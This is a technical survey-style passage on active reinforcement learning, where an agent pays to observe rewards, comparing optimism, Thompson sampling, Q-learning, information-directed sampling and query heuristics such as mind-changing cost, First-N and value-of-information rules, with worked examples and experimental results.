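To compare two policies, the agent subtracts one sum from the other. If both policies take an action equally often, its reward cancels out, however large it is. An unavoidable state-action is one that every policy passes through, so its reward always cancels and querying it can't improve the policy. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting board in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game.

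In Late Fork, the corridor environment of Schulze and Evans, the first two steps are unavoidable. Call their rewards r₁ and r₂, and the rewards at the fork r_L and r_R. The two possible returns are then r₁ + r₂ + r_L and r₁ + r₂ + r_R, which differ by r_L − r_R. So for choosing queries, Late Fork is a two-armed bandit in which each episode is one round. With a query cost of 0.5, querying all three rewards along the way would cost 1.5 per episode, while querying only the reward at the fork would give the same information about which branch is better for 0.5.

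The number of wasted queries grows with the length of the corridor. Krueger and colleagues' long-Y environment has the same shape as Late Fork, with a corridor of length 10 that splits only at the end. The agent should query only the two states at the tips of the Y. An agent that queries each state on its first N visits makes N queries in every state along the corridor, and none of them helps it choose a branch.

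In Early Fork, where the choice comes first, each branch is a chain of actions, so the agent has to compare sums of rewards. If one branch gives rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and the other gives 0, 1 and 1, an agent that observed only the first reward on each branch would choose the wrong branch.

The rule that observing an unavoidable reward is worth nothing assumes that the rewards are independent. If the agent believed that the first step of Late Fork gave the same reward as the left branch, it could learn about the left branch by observing the first reward, without taking that branch. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the agent's prior treats the rewards as independent.

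Krueger and colleagues extend the rule to states that are merely hard to avoid, saying the agent should never query these either. That seems too strong. If one policy visits a state in 95 per cent of episodes and another in 90 per cent, the reward there contributes only a twentieth of its size to the difference between their expected returns. The value of observing that reward is small, but it can still exceed c if enough episodes remain or the reward might be very large.

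Reaching a reward can also add to the cost of observing it. In a bandit, the agent can query any arm in any round. In a larger environment, it may have to spend most of an episode reaching the state it wants to learn about, and chance may prevent it from arriving. If going there means giving up a return of 3, the observation costs 3 + c in total, and an agent that fails to arrive loses that return without observing the reward.

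### Learning the transitions first

To know which state-actions are unavoidable, the agent has to know where its actions lead. It can learn this without querying, because it always sees the next state. Unlike in a bandit, then, the agent learns something even when it doesn't query, so the argument against waiting no longer holds. Krueger and colleagues note that in some environments the optimal agent explores the transitions first and begins to query only once it knows which rewards matter.

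Suppose an environment has ten squares, eight in a shared corridor and one at the end of each of two branches. Moves always have the same result, but the agent starts without a map. Each square gives a reward of 1 or 0, with a flat prior on its probability of giving 1, and each query costs 0.5. If the agent queries every square on its first visit, the total cost is 5. If it instead walks to each end once without querying, it learns that both routes share the same corridor, so it only needs to query the two end squares, at a total cost of 1.

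The agent saves 4 in query costs but starts using its knowledge two episodes later. Observing the reward once at each end square raises its expected return per episode from 1/2 to 7/12. With probability 3/4, at least one observation is a success and the agent can choose a square with an estimate of 2/3; otherwise both estimates are 1/3. The two-episode delay therefore reduces its total expected return by 2 × 1/12, or about 0.17. Exploring first would be a mistake if queries cost so little that the saving was less than this, or if the transitions were so random that the agent needed many episodes to learn them.

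## Why optimism, Thompson sampling and Q-learning do not buy rewards

Krueger and colleagues argue that standard exploration methods can't work when the query is treated as part of the action, as do Schulze and Evans. An agent might use one of these methods if it can't calculate the exact value of a query. A bandit with K arms then has 2K actions, because the agent can play each arm with or without a query, and the algorithm chooses among them as usual.

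### The argument against optimism

An optimistic agent picks the most favourable model that the evidence allows, then takes the actions that would be best if that model were true. The second step is why it does not pay to observe rewards.

If the agent knew every transition probability and every mean reward, a query would cost c and give it no useful information. The best policy for a known model therefore never queries. An optimistic agent plans as if its favourable model were known, so it doesn't query either. Schulze and Evans write that "optimism applied to ARL never queries" (ARL is active reinforcement learning).

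Skipping one query would do little harm by itself, but the agent then receives ⊥ and its beliefs about the rewards stay the same. The most favourable model therefore has the same rewards in the next round, and the agent makes the same choice again. In an ordinary bandit, an overestimated arm soon yields lower rewards than expected, and the agent lowers its estimate. Here the agent can play a bad arm indefinitely without changing its estimate of that arm's reward.

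An optimistic agent never queries when the query cost c is positive, even if it is only one millionth. At c = 0, playing an arm with a query is as good as playing it without one, and an agent that breaks the tie by querying is an ordinary optimistic agent.

Krueger and colleagues draw on partial monitoring, where an agent must sometimes take an action it strongly believes to be inferior because only that action is informative. Every query in an active bandit is such an action, since it is worse than the best choice by at least c. They similarly conclude that "strategies like optimism or Thompson sampling cannot tell us when to query". This is slightly weaker than Schulze and Evans's claim, because it does not rule out using such a strategy to choose the arms and another rule to choose the queries.

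### Thompson sampling and Q-learning

Thompson sampling draws one model at random from the agent's beliefs and acts optimally for it. Whether that model is pessimistic or optimistic, the agent treats it as known for that round, so it doesn't query the reward. If every arm has the same prior, the agent picks an arm at random in each round and never improves.

Thompson sampling, as usually described, also never pays for a query. The agent plays each action with the probability that it is the best one, and an arm played with a query is never best, because the same arm without the query is always better by c. In *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) identify this as a weakness that optimism and Thompson sampling share. Both select only actions that have some chance of being optimal, so neither will select an action purely for the information it provides.

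A Q-learner has no explicit model, but its table has the same gap. With queries as part of the action, the table has two entries for each state and action, and the true values satisfy

Q(s, a with a query) = Q(s, a without a query) − c.

A Q-value assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards. An agent that already acts optimally has nothing left to learn, so the formula has no term for the information gained from a query. Schulze and Evans conclude that a learner relying on Q-values eventually avoids querying any action, and fails wherever some actions need many queries.

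This describes a learner whose table is close to the true values. Before that, its behaviour depends on how it is implemented. An epsilon-greedy learner that explores at random in a tenth of all rounds, and queries in half of those, makes about 2 queries in 40 rounds and 200 in 4,000. It therefore sees some rewards, but the number doesn't depend on their price or on what it still needs to learn.

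The treatment of ⊥ also matters. Suppose an arm succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a query costs 0.5, and the program counts ⊥ as zero. The entry for playing the arm without a query falls towards 0, while the entry for playing it with one approaches 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the learner keeps querying forever. The programmer can prevent this by using each observed reward to update both entries, but then the entry without the query is always higher by the query cost c, and a greedy learner never queries.

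### Two arms and 40 rounds

In the test bandit with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, the best arm earns 32 on average over 40 rounds. An optimistic agent starts with the same estimate and the same bonus for both arms. If it breaks the tie by playing the first arm, it observes ⊥ and learns nothing, so the tie remains and it plays that arm in all 40 rounds. It earns 8 on average if the first arm is the bad one, and 32 if it is the good one.

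If the program is changed slightly so that the bonus shrinks with every play, even when the agent doesn't observe the reward, the agent alternates between the arms. Its expected reward changes to 20, but it still doesn't learn which arm is better.

The next table compares these results with those of two agents that do query, at a price of 0.5 each time. One always plays the better arm but pays to see every reward. The other observes each arm twice and then plays the arm with more successes, breaking ties at random. It picks the wrong arm about 10 per cent of the time.

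| Strategy | Expected return, 40 rounds | Expected return, 4,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm, no queries | 32 | 3,200 |
| Optimism, stuck on the worse arm | 8 | 800 |
| Thompson sampling | 20 | 2,000 |
| Best arm, a query in every round | 12 | 1,200 |
| Two observations of each arm, then no queries | 26.6 | 2,947 |

Four queries, at a total cost of 2, are enough to beat Thompson sampling by 6.6 over 40 rounds and by more than 900 over 4,000.

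### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to force the agent to query in every round. Any ordinary algorithm then works as designed, but the agent keeps paying c long after it has found the best arm. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does for an agent that never queries. The table shows that when c is 0.5, the agent does worse than choosing at random. It would do better if c were 0.1, but it would still gain by no longer querying once it was fairly sure which arm was best.

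Another possible repair is to give the query an exploration bonus that shrinks as the agent observes more rewards. Neither Krueger and colleagues nor Schulze and Evans analyze this, so what follows is reasoning from the definitions, not a published result. If the bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of rewards the agent has observed from an arm, then playing that arm with a query looks better than playing it without one as long as 1/√N is greater than the query cost c. With c = 0.5, the agent stops querying an arm after four observations, whether the horizon is 40 rounds or a million.

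Four observations of each arm may be enough when the mean rewards are 0.2 and 0.8, but not when they are 0.5 and 0.6. In the second case, the agent picks the worse arm about 39 per cent of the time. Choosing that arm for a million rounds loses 100,000 in reward, so the expected loss is about 39,000. With 400 observations of each arm, the agent would incur 400 in query costs and pick the worse arm only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

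Using the UCB1 bonus, √(2 ln t / N), changes the number of queries but doesn't make that number depend on the horizon. At a price of 0.5 per observation, the limit for the arm the agent is playing anyway becomes 8·ln t observations, which is about 29 by round 40 and 66 by round 4,000. This limit keeps rising even though observations become less valuable over time.

A bonus of this kind also makes the agent buy rewards that can't affect any decision, because the bonus depends only on how often the agent has seen each reward. In Late Fork, the corridor with a choice at its end, the 1/√N bonus would make the agent buy each of the two unavoidable rewards four times, wasting 4 in query costs. A designer could multiply the bonus by the number of episodes left and set it to zero wherever the reward can't change the policy, but it would then be an estimate of the value of information. Research on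 monitored decision processes has produced other bonuses for rewards that may stay hidden.

The third repair separates the choice of action from the decision to query. In Krueger and colleagues' algorithms for MDPs, the agent draws a reward function from its beliefs and plans for it, as in ordinary posterior sampling, but uses the plan only to choose actions. A separate rule determines when it queries rewards. In the simplest version, the agent queries the reward for each state-action pair the first N times it visits that pair. Their bandit algorithm similarly uses a separate test to determine whether to keep querying. Until the test fails, the agent uses a standard bandit algorithm to pick arms and queries their rewards. After that, it plays the arm that looks best for the remaining rounds.

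Optimism can have the same limited role. Confidence-budget matching, an algorithm for problems with a label budget, picks arms optimistically, but whether it queries depends on how the agent's uncertainty compares with the budget.

The argument therefore rules out these methods only for deciding whether to query. If the agent judges a query within a single fixed model, it always appears to be worth −c, however uncertain the agent is and however many rounds remain. Optimism and Thompson sampling can still be good ways to choose an arm once the agent has decided to query. In an MDP, the agent can also still use them to explore the transitions, which takes no queries.

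An agent that never queries can still do well. In one of Krueger and colleagues' test environments, a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, such an agent did remarkably well at a query cost of 10. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task and to a prior that was optimistic about the rewards, which probably sent the agent in a useful direction even though it observed no rewards.

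### A bad arm that teaches a lot

Optimistic algorithms can fail to gather useful information even when observing rewards is free. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, study linear bandits, in which every arm is a list of known numbers. An arm's mean reward is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in an unknown list θ. All arms share θ, so a reward from one arm is evidence about the others.

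One of their examples has three arms and two unknown numbers:

- Arm 1 is (1, 0).
- Arm 2 is (0, 1).
- Arm 3 is (1 − ε, αε), where ε is very small and α is greater than 1.

The true θ is (1, 0), so arm 1 is the best with a mean reward of 1, arm 3 is almost as good at 1 − ε, and arm 2 is very poor at 0. Since the agent plays arm 1 most of the time, it soon learns the first number in θ. It still has to check that the second number isn't greater than 1/α, because arm 3 would then be better than arm 1.

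Playing arm 3 loses only ε per round, but the second number hardly affects its reward, so random noise hides the difference. Over n rounds, the agent needs about 2·ln n/ε² plays of arm 3 to be sure enough, for a total loss of about (2/ε)·ln n. Playing arm 2 loses 1 per round, but its reward reveals the second number directly, so about 2α²·ln n plays are enough, for a total loss of about 2α²·ln n. With α = 2 and ε = 0.01, the total loss is about 200·ln n without arm 2 and 8·ln n with it.

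An optimistic agent gives up this advantage. It plays arm 2 only until it is confident that arm 2 isn't the best, which takes fewer plays than finding out whether arm 3 is. It then has to learn the rest from arm 3, and its loss grows in proportion to 1/ε. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove this for optimistic algorithms with the usual confidence sets, choosing the third arm to suit the size of the set. They argue that Thompson sampling fails in the same way, because after enough plays of arm 2 the agent almost never draws a θ that makes it the best arm.

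*Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (Bian and Tan, 2024) proposes a family of algorithms that compare how much worse an arm looks with how uncertain its estimate is. On the three-arm example, these algorithms did significantly better than the standard optimistic algorithm and Thompson sampling.

In the linear bandit, an optimistic agent learns too slowly, but its regret still grows only as ln n. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that optimism and Thompson sampling are both close to optimal in the worst case over all linear bandits. In an active bandit, an optimistic agent learns nothing about the rewards, and its regret grows in proportion to n. The agent in the linear bandit tried arm 2 for a while because it could have been the best arm, and it kept getting evidence from arms 1 and 3 afterwards. In an active bandit, the agent gets evidence from an arm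 only when it queries, and it never does so because a query could never be the best action.

### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy developed information-directed sampling to deal with actions that are valuable only for what they reveal. In one of their examples, actions are numbered 0 to 100. One action from 1 to 100, numbered θ, always gives a reward of 1, and the others in that range give 0. Action 0 gives a reward of 1/(2θ). This is at most 0.5, so action 0 can't be the best, but its reward identifies θ immediately. Optimism and Thompson sampling never choose action 0. They try the other actions one at a time and waste 49.5 rounds on average. Information-directed sampling chooses action 0 once, losing less than 1 in reward, and plays action θ from then on.

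The method compares two quantities in every round. One is the expected regret of an action in that round. The other is its information gain, which is how much the agent expects its uncertainty about the best action to shrink. This uncertainty is measurable in bits: one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The agent then chooses the probabilities with which it will take each action so as to minimize

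(expected regret)² / (expected information gain).

While the agent is uncertain, it can't rely solely on an action that reveals nothing, because the ratio would be infinite. The square comes from the proof of the regret bound. If the ratio never exceeds Ψ and the agent's initial uncertainty is H, its expected regret over n rounds is at most √(Ψ·H·n).

Applied to an active bandit, this gives a simple rule. Suppose the agent knows that one arm succeeds 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, but not which is which. Without a query, either arm has an expected regret of 0.3. A query adds 0.5 to the regret and provides 0.28 bits of information. If the agent queries with probability p, the ratio is

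(0.3 + 0.5p)² / (0.28p),

which is lowest at p = 0.6. More generally, let δ be the expected regret of playing the best-looking arm without a query. In this bandit the agent should then query with probability δ/c, or always if δ is greater than c. After one observation δ falls to 0.12, and the agent queries with probability 0.24. After a second observation that agrees with the first, the probability is 0.07. So the agent looks less often as it becomes more certain, and less often when queries are expensive.

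The agent has to randomize because its rule depends only on its current beliefs. Those beliefs don't change after it sees ⊥, so a deterministic rule that once declined to query would never query again. Russo and Van Roy make this point with a bandit in which one arm is known to succeed half the time and the other succeeds either 75 or 25 per cent of the time.

The same bandit shows how information-directed sampling differs from valuing one observation at a time. Suppose the agent gives the uncertain arm a 20 per cent chance of being the good one. A single success raises its estimate for that arm only to 0.46, so it would still prefer the known arm, and the one-step value of the observation is zero. But the success also raises the probability that the uncertain arm is better from 20 to 43 per cent. Information-directed sampling includes this change in the information gained, so it sometimes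 tries the arm.

Russo and Van Roy's version also ignores irrelevant information, since it counts only what the agent learns about the best action. If rewards are independent, an agent using it would never pay to observe the unavoidable ones in Late Fork.

Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020), in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, extended the method to games in which an action's reward and the observation it provides can be entirely separate. They distinguish two conditions:

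- A game is locally observable if the agent can learn what it needs by taking only actions that might be the best. Ordinary bandits satisfy this condition.
- A game is globally observable if the agent can learn what it needs by using all its actions, including those it knows to be inferior.

Active bandits are globally but not locally observable. The best action is always to pull an arm without querying its reward, and doing so reveals nothing. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes another example, apple tasting. A seller can taste an apple to find out whether it is rotten, but then can't sell it. If the seller doesn't taste it, a customer may get a rotten apple, and the seller never finds out.

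The 2023 paper notes that optimism and Thompson sampling can't guarantee sublinear regret in all such games. Information-directed sampling achieves the best possible growth rate, up to logarithmic factors, in every linear game with a finite number of actions. These games have no states, so the result covers active bandits but not active reinforcement learning in MDPs. The version that Kirschner and colleagues analyze also measures information about all the unknown quantities together, so it would place some value on observing a reward that can't affect the agent's choice.

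*Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) closes the gap that Lattimore and Szepesvári found. Kirschner and colleagues' version of the algorithm measures information by how well it rules out the possibility that another arm is better. They prove that it achieves the lowest possible factor in front of ln n for linear bandits with a single best arm. The proof assumes that playing the best arm provides some information, but playing an arm without querying its reward provides none. They suggest setting a minimum probability of exploring, which they believe would make the assumption unnecessary.

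For an agent with a known horizon, the main weakness of information-directed sampling is that it doesn't account for the number of remaining rounds. Russo and Van Roy designed it for long horizons, where the best decision changes little between rounds. The probability of querying, δ/c, is the same in the first round as in the last, when a query is worthless. In the 40-round test bandit, where complete knowledge is worth only 12, an agent following the rule would buy a query that costs 13 with probability 0.3/13 in each round. The chance of at least one purchase is about 61 per cent.

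Over a long horizon the rule has the opposite flaw, because it delays queries that the agent should make immediately. If δ is less than c, the agent waits c/δ rounds on average for each query, counting the round in which it makes the query. Its expected regret in each of these rounds is 2δ, so each observation adds 2c to its regret. Querying at once would add only c + δ. With c = 12 and a horizon of 4,000 rounds, the first observation adds 24 under the rule and 12.3 without the delay.

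## Rules of thumb for when and where to query

Krueger and colleagues designed several rules that tell an agent with a known horizon when to query, while a standard algorithm chooses its actions. None comes with a proof that it is close to optimal, but they take little enough computation to use where the exact calculation is infeasible.

### The mind-changing cost heuristic

In a bandit, a rule only has to find the point at which the agent stops querying for good. Valuing one query at a time puts that point too early, so the mind-changing cost heuristic of Krueger and colleagues considers a whole series of queries. The agent queries as long as

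c·m̂ < α × (expected regret of committing now).

Here m̂ is a rough estimate of how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best one. For an arm i that currently looks inferior, it is

m̂ = 2·((Tᵢ + 1)·Δ̂ᵢ)², rounded up, and at least 1,

where Tᵢ is the number of rewards the agent has seen from that arm and Δ̂ᵢ is the distance between its estimate and the highest one. The agent calculates this for every arm except the current best and uses the smallest result. The published formula takes the minimum over all arms, but the best arm's distance from itself is zero, so including it would make m̂ equal to 1 in every round. Krueger and colleagues don't derive the formula. The square fits the way chance works, though: to raise an average over T rewards by Δ, an arm needs about T·Δ more successes than expected, and a surplus of that size typically takes a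 number of rewards proportional to its square.

The expected regret of committing to the best-looking arm is the expected loss per round times the number of rounds left. A program can estimate the loss per round by repeatedly drawing a success rate for every arm from the agent's beliefs and averaging the gap between the highest draw and the best-looking arm's draw. The result is the value of perfect information, which is more than m̂ queries can provide. The designer can correct for this by setting α below 1.

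The next table shows the rule applied to the test bandit with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, 40 rounds and a query cost of 0.5. The agent starts with flat priors and tries the arms in turn.

| Rewards seen so far | m̂ | c·m̂ | Expected regret of committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 40 × 1/6 = 6.67 |
| Success on arm 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 39 × 1/12 = 3.25 |
| Success on arm 1, failure on arm 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 38 × 1/30 = 1.27 |
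| Two successes on arm 1, failure on arm 2 | 2 | 1 | 37 × 1/60 = 0.62 |

In the last row the estimates are 3/4 and 1/3, so the distance is 5/12. The formula gives 2 × (2 × 5/12)² = 1.39, which rounds up to 2. With α = 1, the agent therefore queries three times and then plays arm 1 for the remaining 37 rounds. The third row shows how rough m̂ is, since m̂ is 1 there but arm 2 would need three successes in a row to match arm 1's estimate.

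With α = 0.1, the agent stops after one query, whatever the result, because a tenth of 3.25 is less than 0.5. It then plays the better arm 80 per cent of the time and has an expected return of 26.5. Observing each arm twice gives an expected return of 26.6, so a large change in α makes little difference on this bandit.

The price of a query matters more. Suppose an agent with 10,000 rounds has seen three successes and one failure on arm 1, and one success and three failures on arm 2. Then m̂ is 6, and the expected regret of committing is about 137. At c = 2, six queries cost 12, so the agent keeps querying, even with α = 0.1. At c = 50, they cost 300, so it commits to arm 1.

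### How the rule did in bandits

Krueger and colleagues tested the rule on Bernoulli arms over 10,000 rounds, with query costs of 2 and 50. All the algorithms used DMED (deterministic minimum empirical divergence) to choose arms and differed only in when they queried. DMED is based on the likelihood that an arm with poor results so far is actually the best. *Stochastic Bandit Based on Empirical Moments* (2011) explains that this likelihood shrinks exponentially with the number of samples.

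One competing rule used the knowledge gradient. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) defines this as how much one more measurement is expected to raise the highest estimate, again a one-step value. Krueger and colleagues used a version that looks several queries ahead. They knew of no efficient way to calculate it for Bernoulli arms, so they approximated the agent's beliefs with normal distributions. A second rule queried with probability 1/t in round t, or about ten times in 10,000 rounds. A third stopped querying once DMED had settled on a single arm.

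The mind-changing rule never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance varied less between the two query costs. The second and third alternatives don't factor in the query cost, and Krueger and colleagues say this is why they sometimes did badly. For example, ten queries cost 20 at c = 2, while playing an arm that is 0.1 worse than the best for the whole horizon loses 1,000.

Another test had six arms, one with a success rate of 0.7, one with 0.5 and four with 0.4, and each query cost 2. Always playing the second-best arm would lose 2,000, the cost of 1,000 queries. The mind-changing rule had slightly lower regret on average than an agent that stopped querying at a round fixed in advance. It was also much less sensitive to the choice of α than the other agent was to the choice of stopping round. This is an advantage because the best stopping round depends on the success rates,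 which are unknown beforehand.

Tucker and colleagues later tested the rule against their own algorithms on pairs of arms, using an upper confidence bound instead of DMED to choose between them. The mind-changing rule committed earlier and was much more likely to commit to the wrong arm. It did well when the arms were close or the horizon was short, because such mistakes then lost little reward, but it fell behind when the difference was larger or the horizon longer. Two of their algorithms did better than the rule at query costs of 1 or less, and worse at higher costs (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023, *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material*). They had set α to 0.1, which seemed the best value in the original experiments. A low α makes the agent stop sooner, so it probably accounts for some of the wrong choices.

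### Querying the first N visits

In a Markov decision process, the agent also has to decide where to query. Krueger and colleagues' simplest rule for a posterior-sampling agent is to query the reward on each of the first N visits to every state-action. The agent needs only a counter for each state-action. When it takes an action whose counter is below N, it queries the reward and adds 1 to the counter.

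The difficulty is choosing N, since the best value depends on the query cost, the number of episodes and how noisy the rewards are. Simulated query rollouts (SQR) choose it by trial runs inside the agent's own model:

1. Draw an environment from the agent's current beliefs.
2. For each candidate N, simulate the agent in that environment over all the episodes. The simulated agent starts from the real agent's beliefs and learns about rewards only through its simulated queries.
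3. Add up the simulated rewards, including those it didn't observe, and subtract the query costs.
4. Repeat this for other environments if time allows, and use the N with the highest average.

SQR takes the price and the horizon into account automatically, but it is slow. With five candidates and 4,096 episodes, each sampled environment requires about 20,000 simulated episodes. Repeating this before every real episode, each time for the episodes that remain, would take about 42 million. Krueger and colleagues therefore limit SQR to a small set of candidates. They also propose an approximate version, ASQR, in which the simulated agent learns the rewards it wants to query without having to reach them. The agent can run ASQR at the start of every episode to fit N to the time left.

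ASQR underestimates what it takes to gather information wherever a state is hard to reach. Both versions also choose one N for the whole environment, so they still query rewards that can't affect any decision.

### A separate number for each reward

The remaining rules estimate the value of information separately for each state-action. They compare two agents, one that knows the reward R(s, a) and one that doesn't. Each follows the policy that looks best given what it knows, and the difference between their returns, averaged over environments drawn from the agent's beliefs, is the value of information (VOI) per episode. There are two versions:

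- Greedy VOI compares the current agent with the same agent after it has learned R(s, a).
- Omniscient VOI compares an agent that knows every reward except R(s, a) with one that knows them all.

The agent then queries that state-action up to

N(s, a) = k·E·VOI/c

times, where E is the number of episodes left and k sets how eager the agent is to query. For an unavoidable state-action the VOI is zero, so the agent never queries it.

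An earlier method, from *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013), uses a similar estimate for ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent samples several complete MDPs from its beliefs, solves each one, and calculates what it would gain from knowing an action's true Q-value. It gains only if an action that looked inferior turns out to be the best, or if the one that looked best turns out to be worse than the runner-up. The agent adds the average gain to the action's estimated Q-value and takes the action with the highest sum. The method has no query cost, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to stop querying.

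Greedy and omniscient VOI can disagree about whether to query. Suppose a left branch gives a known total reward of 1.6, and a right branch has two unknown rewards, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning that one of them is 1 raises the right branch's expected total only to 1.5, so the agent still goes left, and the greedy value of querying each reward is zero. But with probability 1/4 both are 1, and going right then gives 0.4 more than going left. Omniscient VOI assumes the agent already knows the other reward, so it values each query at 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.1. With 1,000 episodes left, c = 1 and k = 1, an agent using the greedy rule never queries either reward, while the omniscient rule allows 100 queries of each.

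The second example has two arms. Each arm's reward is fixed at either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Learning one arm's reward raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.75, so the arm's greedy value is 0.25. Its omniscient value is zero, because an agent that already knows the other arm's reward doesn't need to query this one. It plays the other arm if that reward is 1, and otherwise plays the unknown arm, which can't be worse. The omniscient rule would therefore query neither arm.

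### The chain, the long-Y and the grid

Krueger and colleagues tested these rules in three environments, for 4,096 episodes each, with query costs of 1 and 10. The agent knew all the transitions and the variance of the reward noise, which was 1. Its prior for each reward was a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The first environment was a chain of ten states in which the agent can move left or right and earns a reward only at the far end, by moving right at every step. An inefficient explorer needs on the order of 2^10, or about 1,000, episodes to learn this. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, had used similar chains to show how badly inefficient exploration can fail. When observing rewards was free, posterior sampling learned the best policy in every run, on chains of up to 100 states. The second environment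 was the long-Y, in which only the two tips are worth querying. The third was a 4×4 grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else.

Krueger and colleagues also included two baselines. One queried each state-action up to 25 times, and the other made the same total number of queries without a limit for each state-action. They chose the limit of 25 by hand from earlier experiments, which they note would not usually be possible in a real application.

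The VOI rules did best in the long-Y because they made no queries in the corridor. The ASQR rules did better in the chain, and results in the grid were similar. The VOI rules earned more reward in the chain, but they made so many queries that the added query costs outweighed the extra reward.

The formula for N(s, a) helps explain this excess. At the start, the greedy value of knowing the reward at one tip of the long-Y is about 0.4 per episode. With c = 1 and k = 1, N is therefore 4,096 × 0.4, or about 1,630. The agent recalculates N as it learns, so it stops well before 1,630, but it would still observe each tip about 130 times if the tips kept looking equally good. If it had to fix the number of observations in advance, it would maximize its expected return by observing each tip fewer than 20 times.

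With k = 1, the formula sets N to the value of perfect information divided by the price of one query. Hay and colleagues found that this is the upper limit for the optimal policy, so the rule sets its target at the maximum. Krueger and colleagues suggest a smaller k and planned to try the value of sample information in place of the value of perfect information. Over-querying probably did more damage in the chain than in the long-Y because nearly every action in the chain is avoidable, so information about it has some value, while in the long-Y the excess affects only two states.

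The VOI rules also queried relatively little in the early episodes, when information is most useful. Krueger and colleagues based each estimate on a single sampled environment, and in many samples learning a reward changes nothing, even if it is worth knowing on average. At the start of the long-Y, for instance, learning the reward at one tip changes the agent's choice in only half the samples, so the estimated value is zero in the other half. Averaging over more environments would reduce the problem.

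An agent that never queried did so well in the chain at c = 10 partly because of the price of queries. If the final reward is 1, an agent that reaches the end in every episode earns 4,096. Querying 20 state-actions 25 times each would cost 5,000, which is more than the agent could earn. An agent that never queries can lose at most the final reward in each episode.

The optimistic prior may also have led the agent to the end fairly often. In every episode, posterior sampling draws new rewards from the unchanged prior, under which rewards of 1 or 2 are quite possible anywhere in the chain. When the sample puts a high reward at the far end, the agent already knows the way, so it goes straight there and collects a real reward that it doesn't observe. An agent that chose left or right by coin toss would reach the end about once in 1,000 episodes.

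Krueger and colleagues warn that the results "should not be taken as a rigorous evaluation" of the algorithms. The rules also leave out what the agent gives up to reach a state it plans to query.

### The same rules without a model

All the rules for MDPs so far need a model of the environment. Schulze and Evans adapted two of them to an epsilon-greedy Q-learner, which has no model. The first, First-N, again queries each state-action on its first N visits. After that, the agent no longer picks that action for exploration in that state, since it would learn nothing by doing so.

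The second is a version of the mind-changing rule. The agent queries as long as

c·μ < E·(Q_max − V),

where E is the number of episodes left, Q_max is the most that any policy could still turn out to earn in an episode, and V is the value of the best policy the agent knows. The number μ replaces m̂, which is difficult to estimate in an MDP without prior knowledge, so the designer has to tune it. When the condition fails, the agent stops both querying and exploring, and follows its Q-values from then on.

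One upper bound for Q_max is the highest possible reward times the number of steps, but this can be far too high. Suppose an episode has five steps with rewards of at most 1, and the best policy earns 1 in total. The bound is 5, so the difference stays at 4 even after the agent has found the best policy. With c = 0.5 and μ = 40, the agent keeps querying until only five episodes are left. To make it stop with 20 episodes left, the designer would have to raise μ to 160. The stopping point can therefore depend almost entirely on μ, unlike in the bandit version, where the expected regret shrinks as the agent learns.

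This matches what Schulze and Evans found. The rule did so poorly with one value of μ for all environments that they tuned μ separately for each type of problem. They tuned N only once, on random MDPs with five states and three actions, but First-N still had the higher average return in eight of nine comparisons. The next table shows a few of them. The query cost was 0.5, and standard deviations are in brackets.

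| Environment | Mind-changing rule | First-N |
|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 48.5 (17) | 55.7 (16) |
| Late Fork, size 5, 30 episodes | 25.7 (8.2) | 25.6 (2.5) |
| Late Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 42.1 (13) | 45.2 (5.3) |
| Early Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 39.3 (16) | 42.9 (5.5) |

First-N beat Schulze and Evans's tree-search algorithm on the forks with 50 episodes, though not on the random MDPs. They attribute its success partly to their choice of environments. All the rewards were either 0 or 1, which limits how noisy they can be, and the best actions rarely had nearly equal values, so the same N worked nearly everywhere. No single N would suit two actions whose rewards had variances of 1 and 1,000, because the agent would need a thousand times as many observations of the second to estimate both equally well.

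## Planning over future beliefs with tree search

First-N and the mind-changing rule use a formula separate from the agent's plan to determine when to query. Schulze and Evans also tried making queries part of the plan, so that the agent plans over its possible future beliefs as well as the states it might reach.

### Beliefs as part of the state

In a Bayes-adaptive decision process, each state is a pair (s, b), where s is the agent's state in the environment and b is its current belief about how that environment works. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general definition, in which both the transitions and the rewards may be unknown. Learning changes b, so it is also a transition between states. For example, if an agent's belief about an arm is Beta(1, 1) and it pays to see that arm's reward, its belief moves to Beta(2,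 1) or Beta(1, 2) with equal probability. The current belief determines these probabilities, so the Bayes-adaptive process has no unknown parts and the agent only has to plan in it.

Active reinforcement learning fits this form with two changes. Each action becomes a pair (i, a), where i records whether the agent queries, and the agent doesn't update its belief about the rewards when it receives ⊥. The best expected return from a state and belief is then

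V(s, b) = the highest value, over all pairs (i, a), of R_b(s, a) − i·c + the average of V(s′, b′),

where R_b(s, a) is the expected reward under belief b, and the average runs over the next states and beliefs that could follow. The formula for the exact solution of a bandit is a special case.

A query lowers the first part of this sum by c, but it lets the agent's next beliefs depend on the reward it observes, which raises the average if the agent would act differently under those beliefs. As in the bandit calculation, the average includes the value of any later queries. The equation also determines how to handle unavoidable rewards and when to explore the transitions first, so the agent needs no special rules for either.

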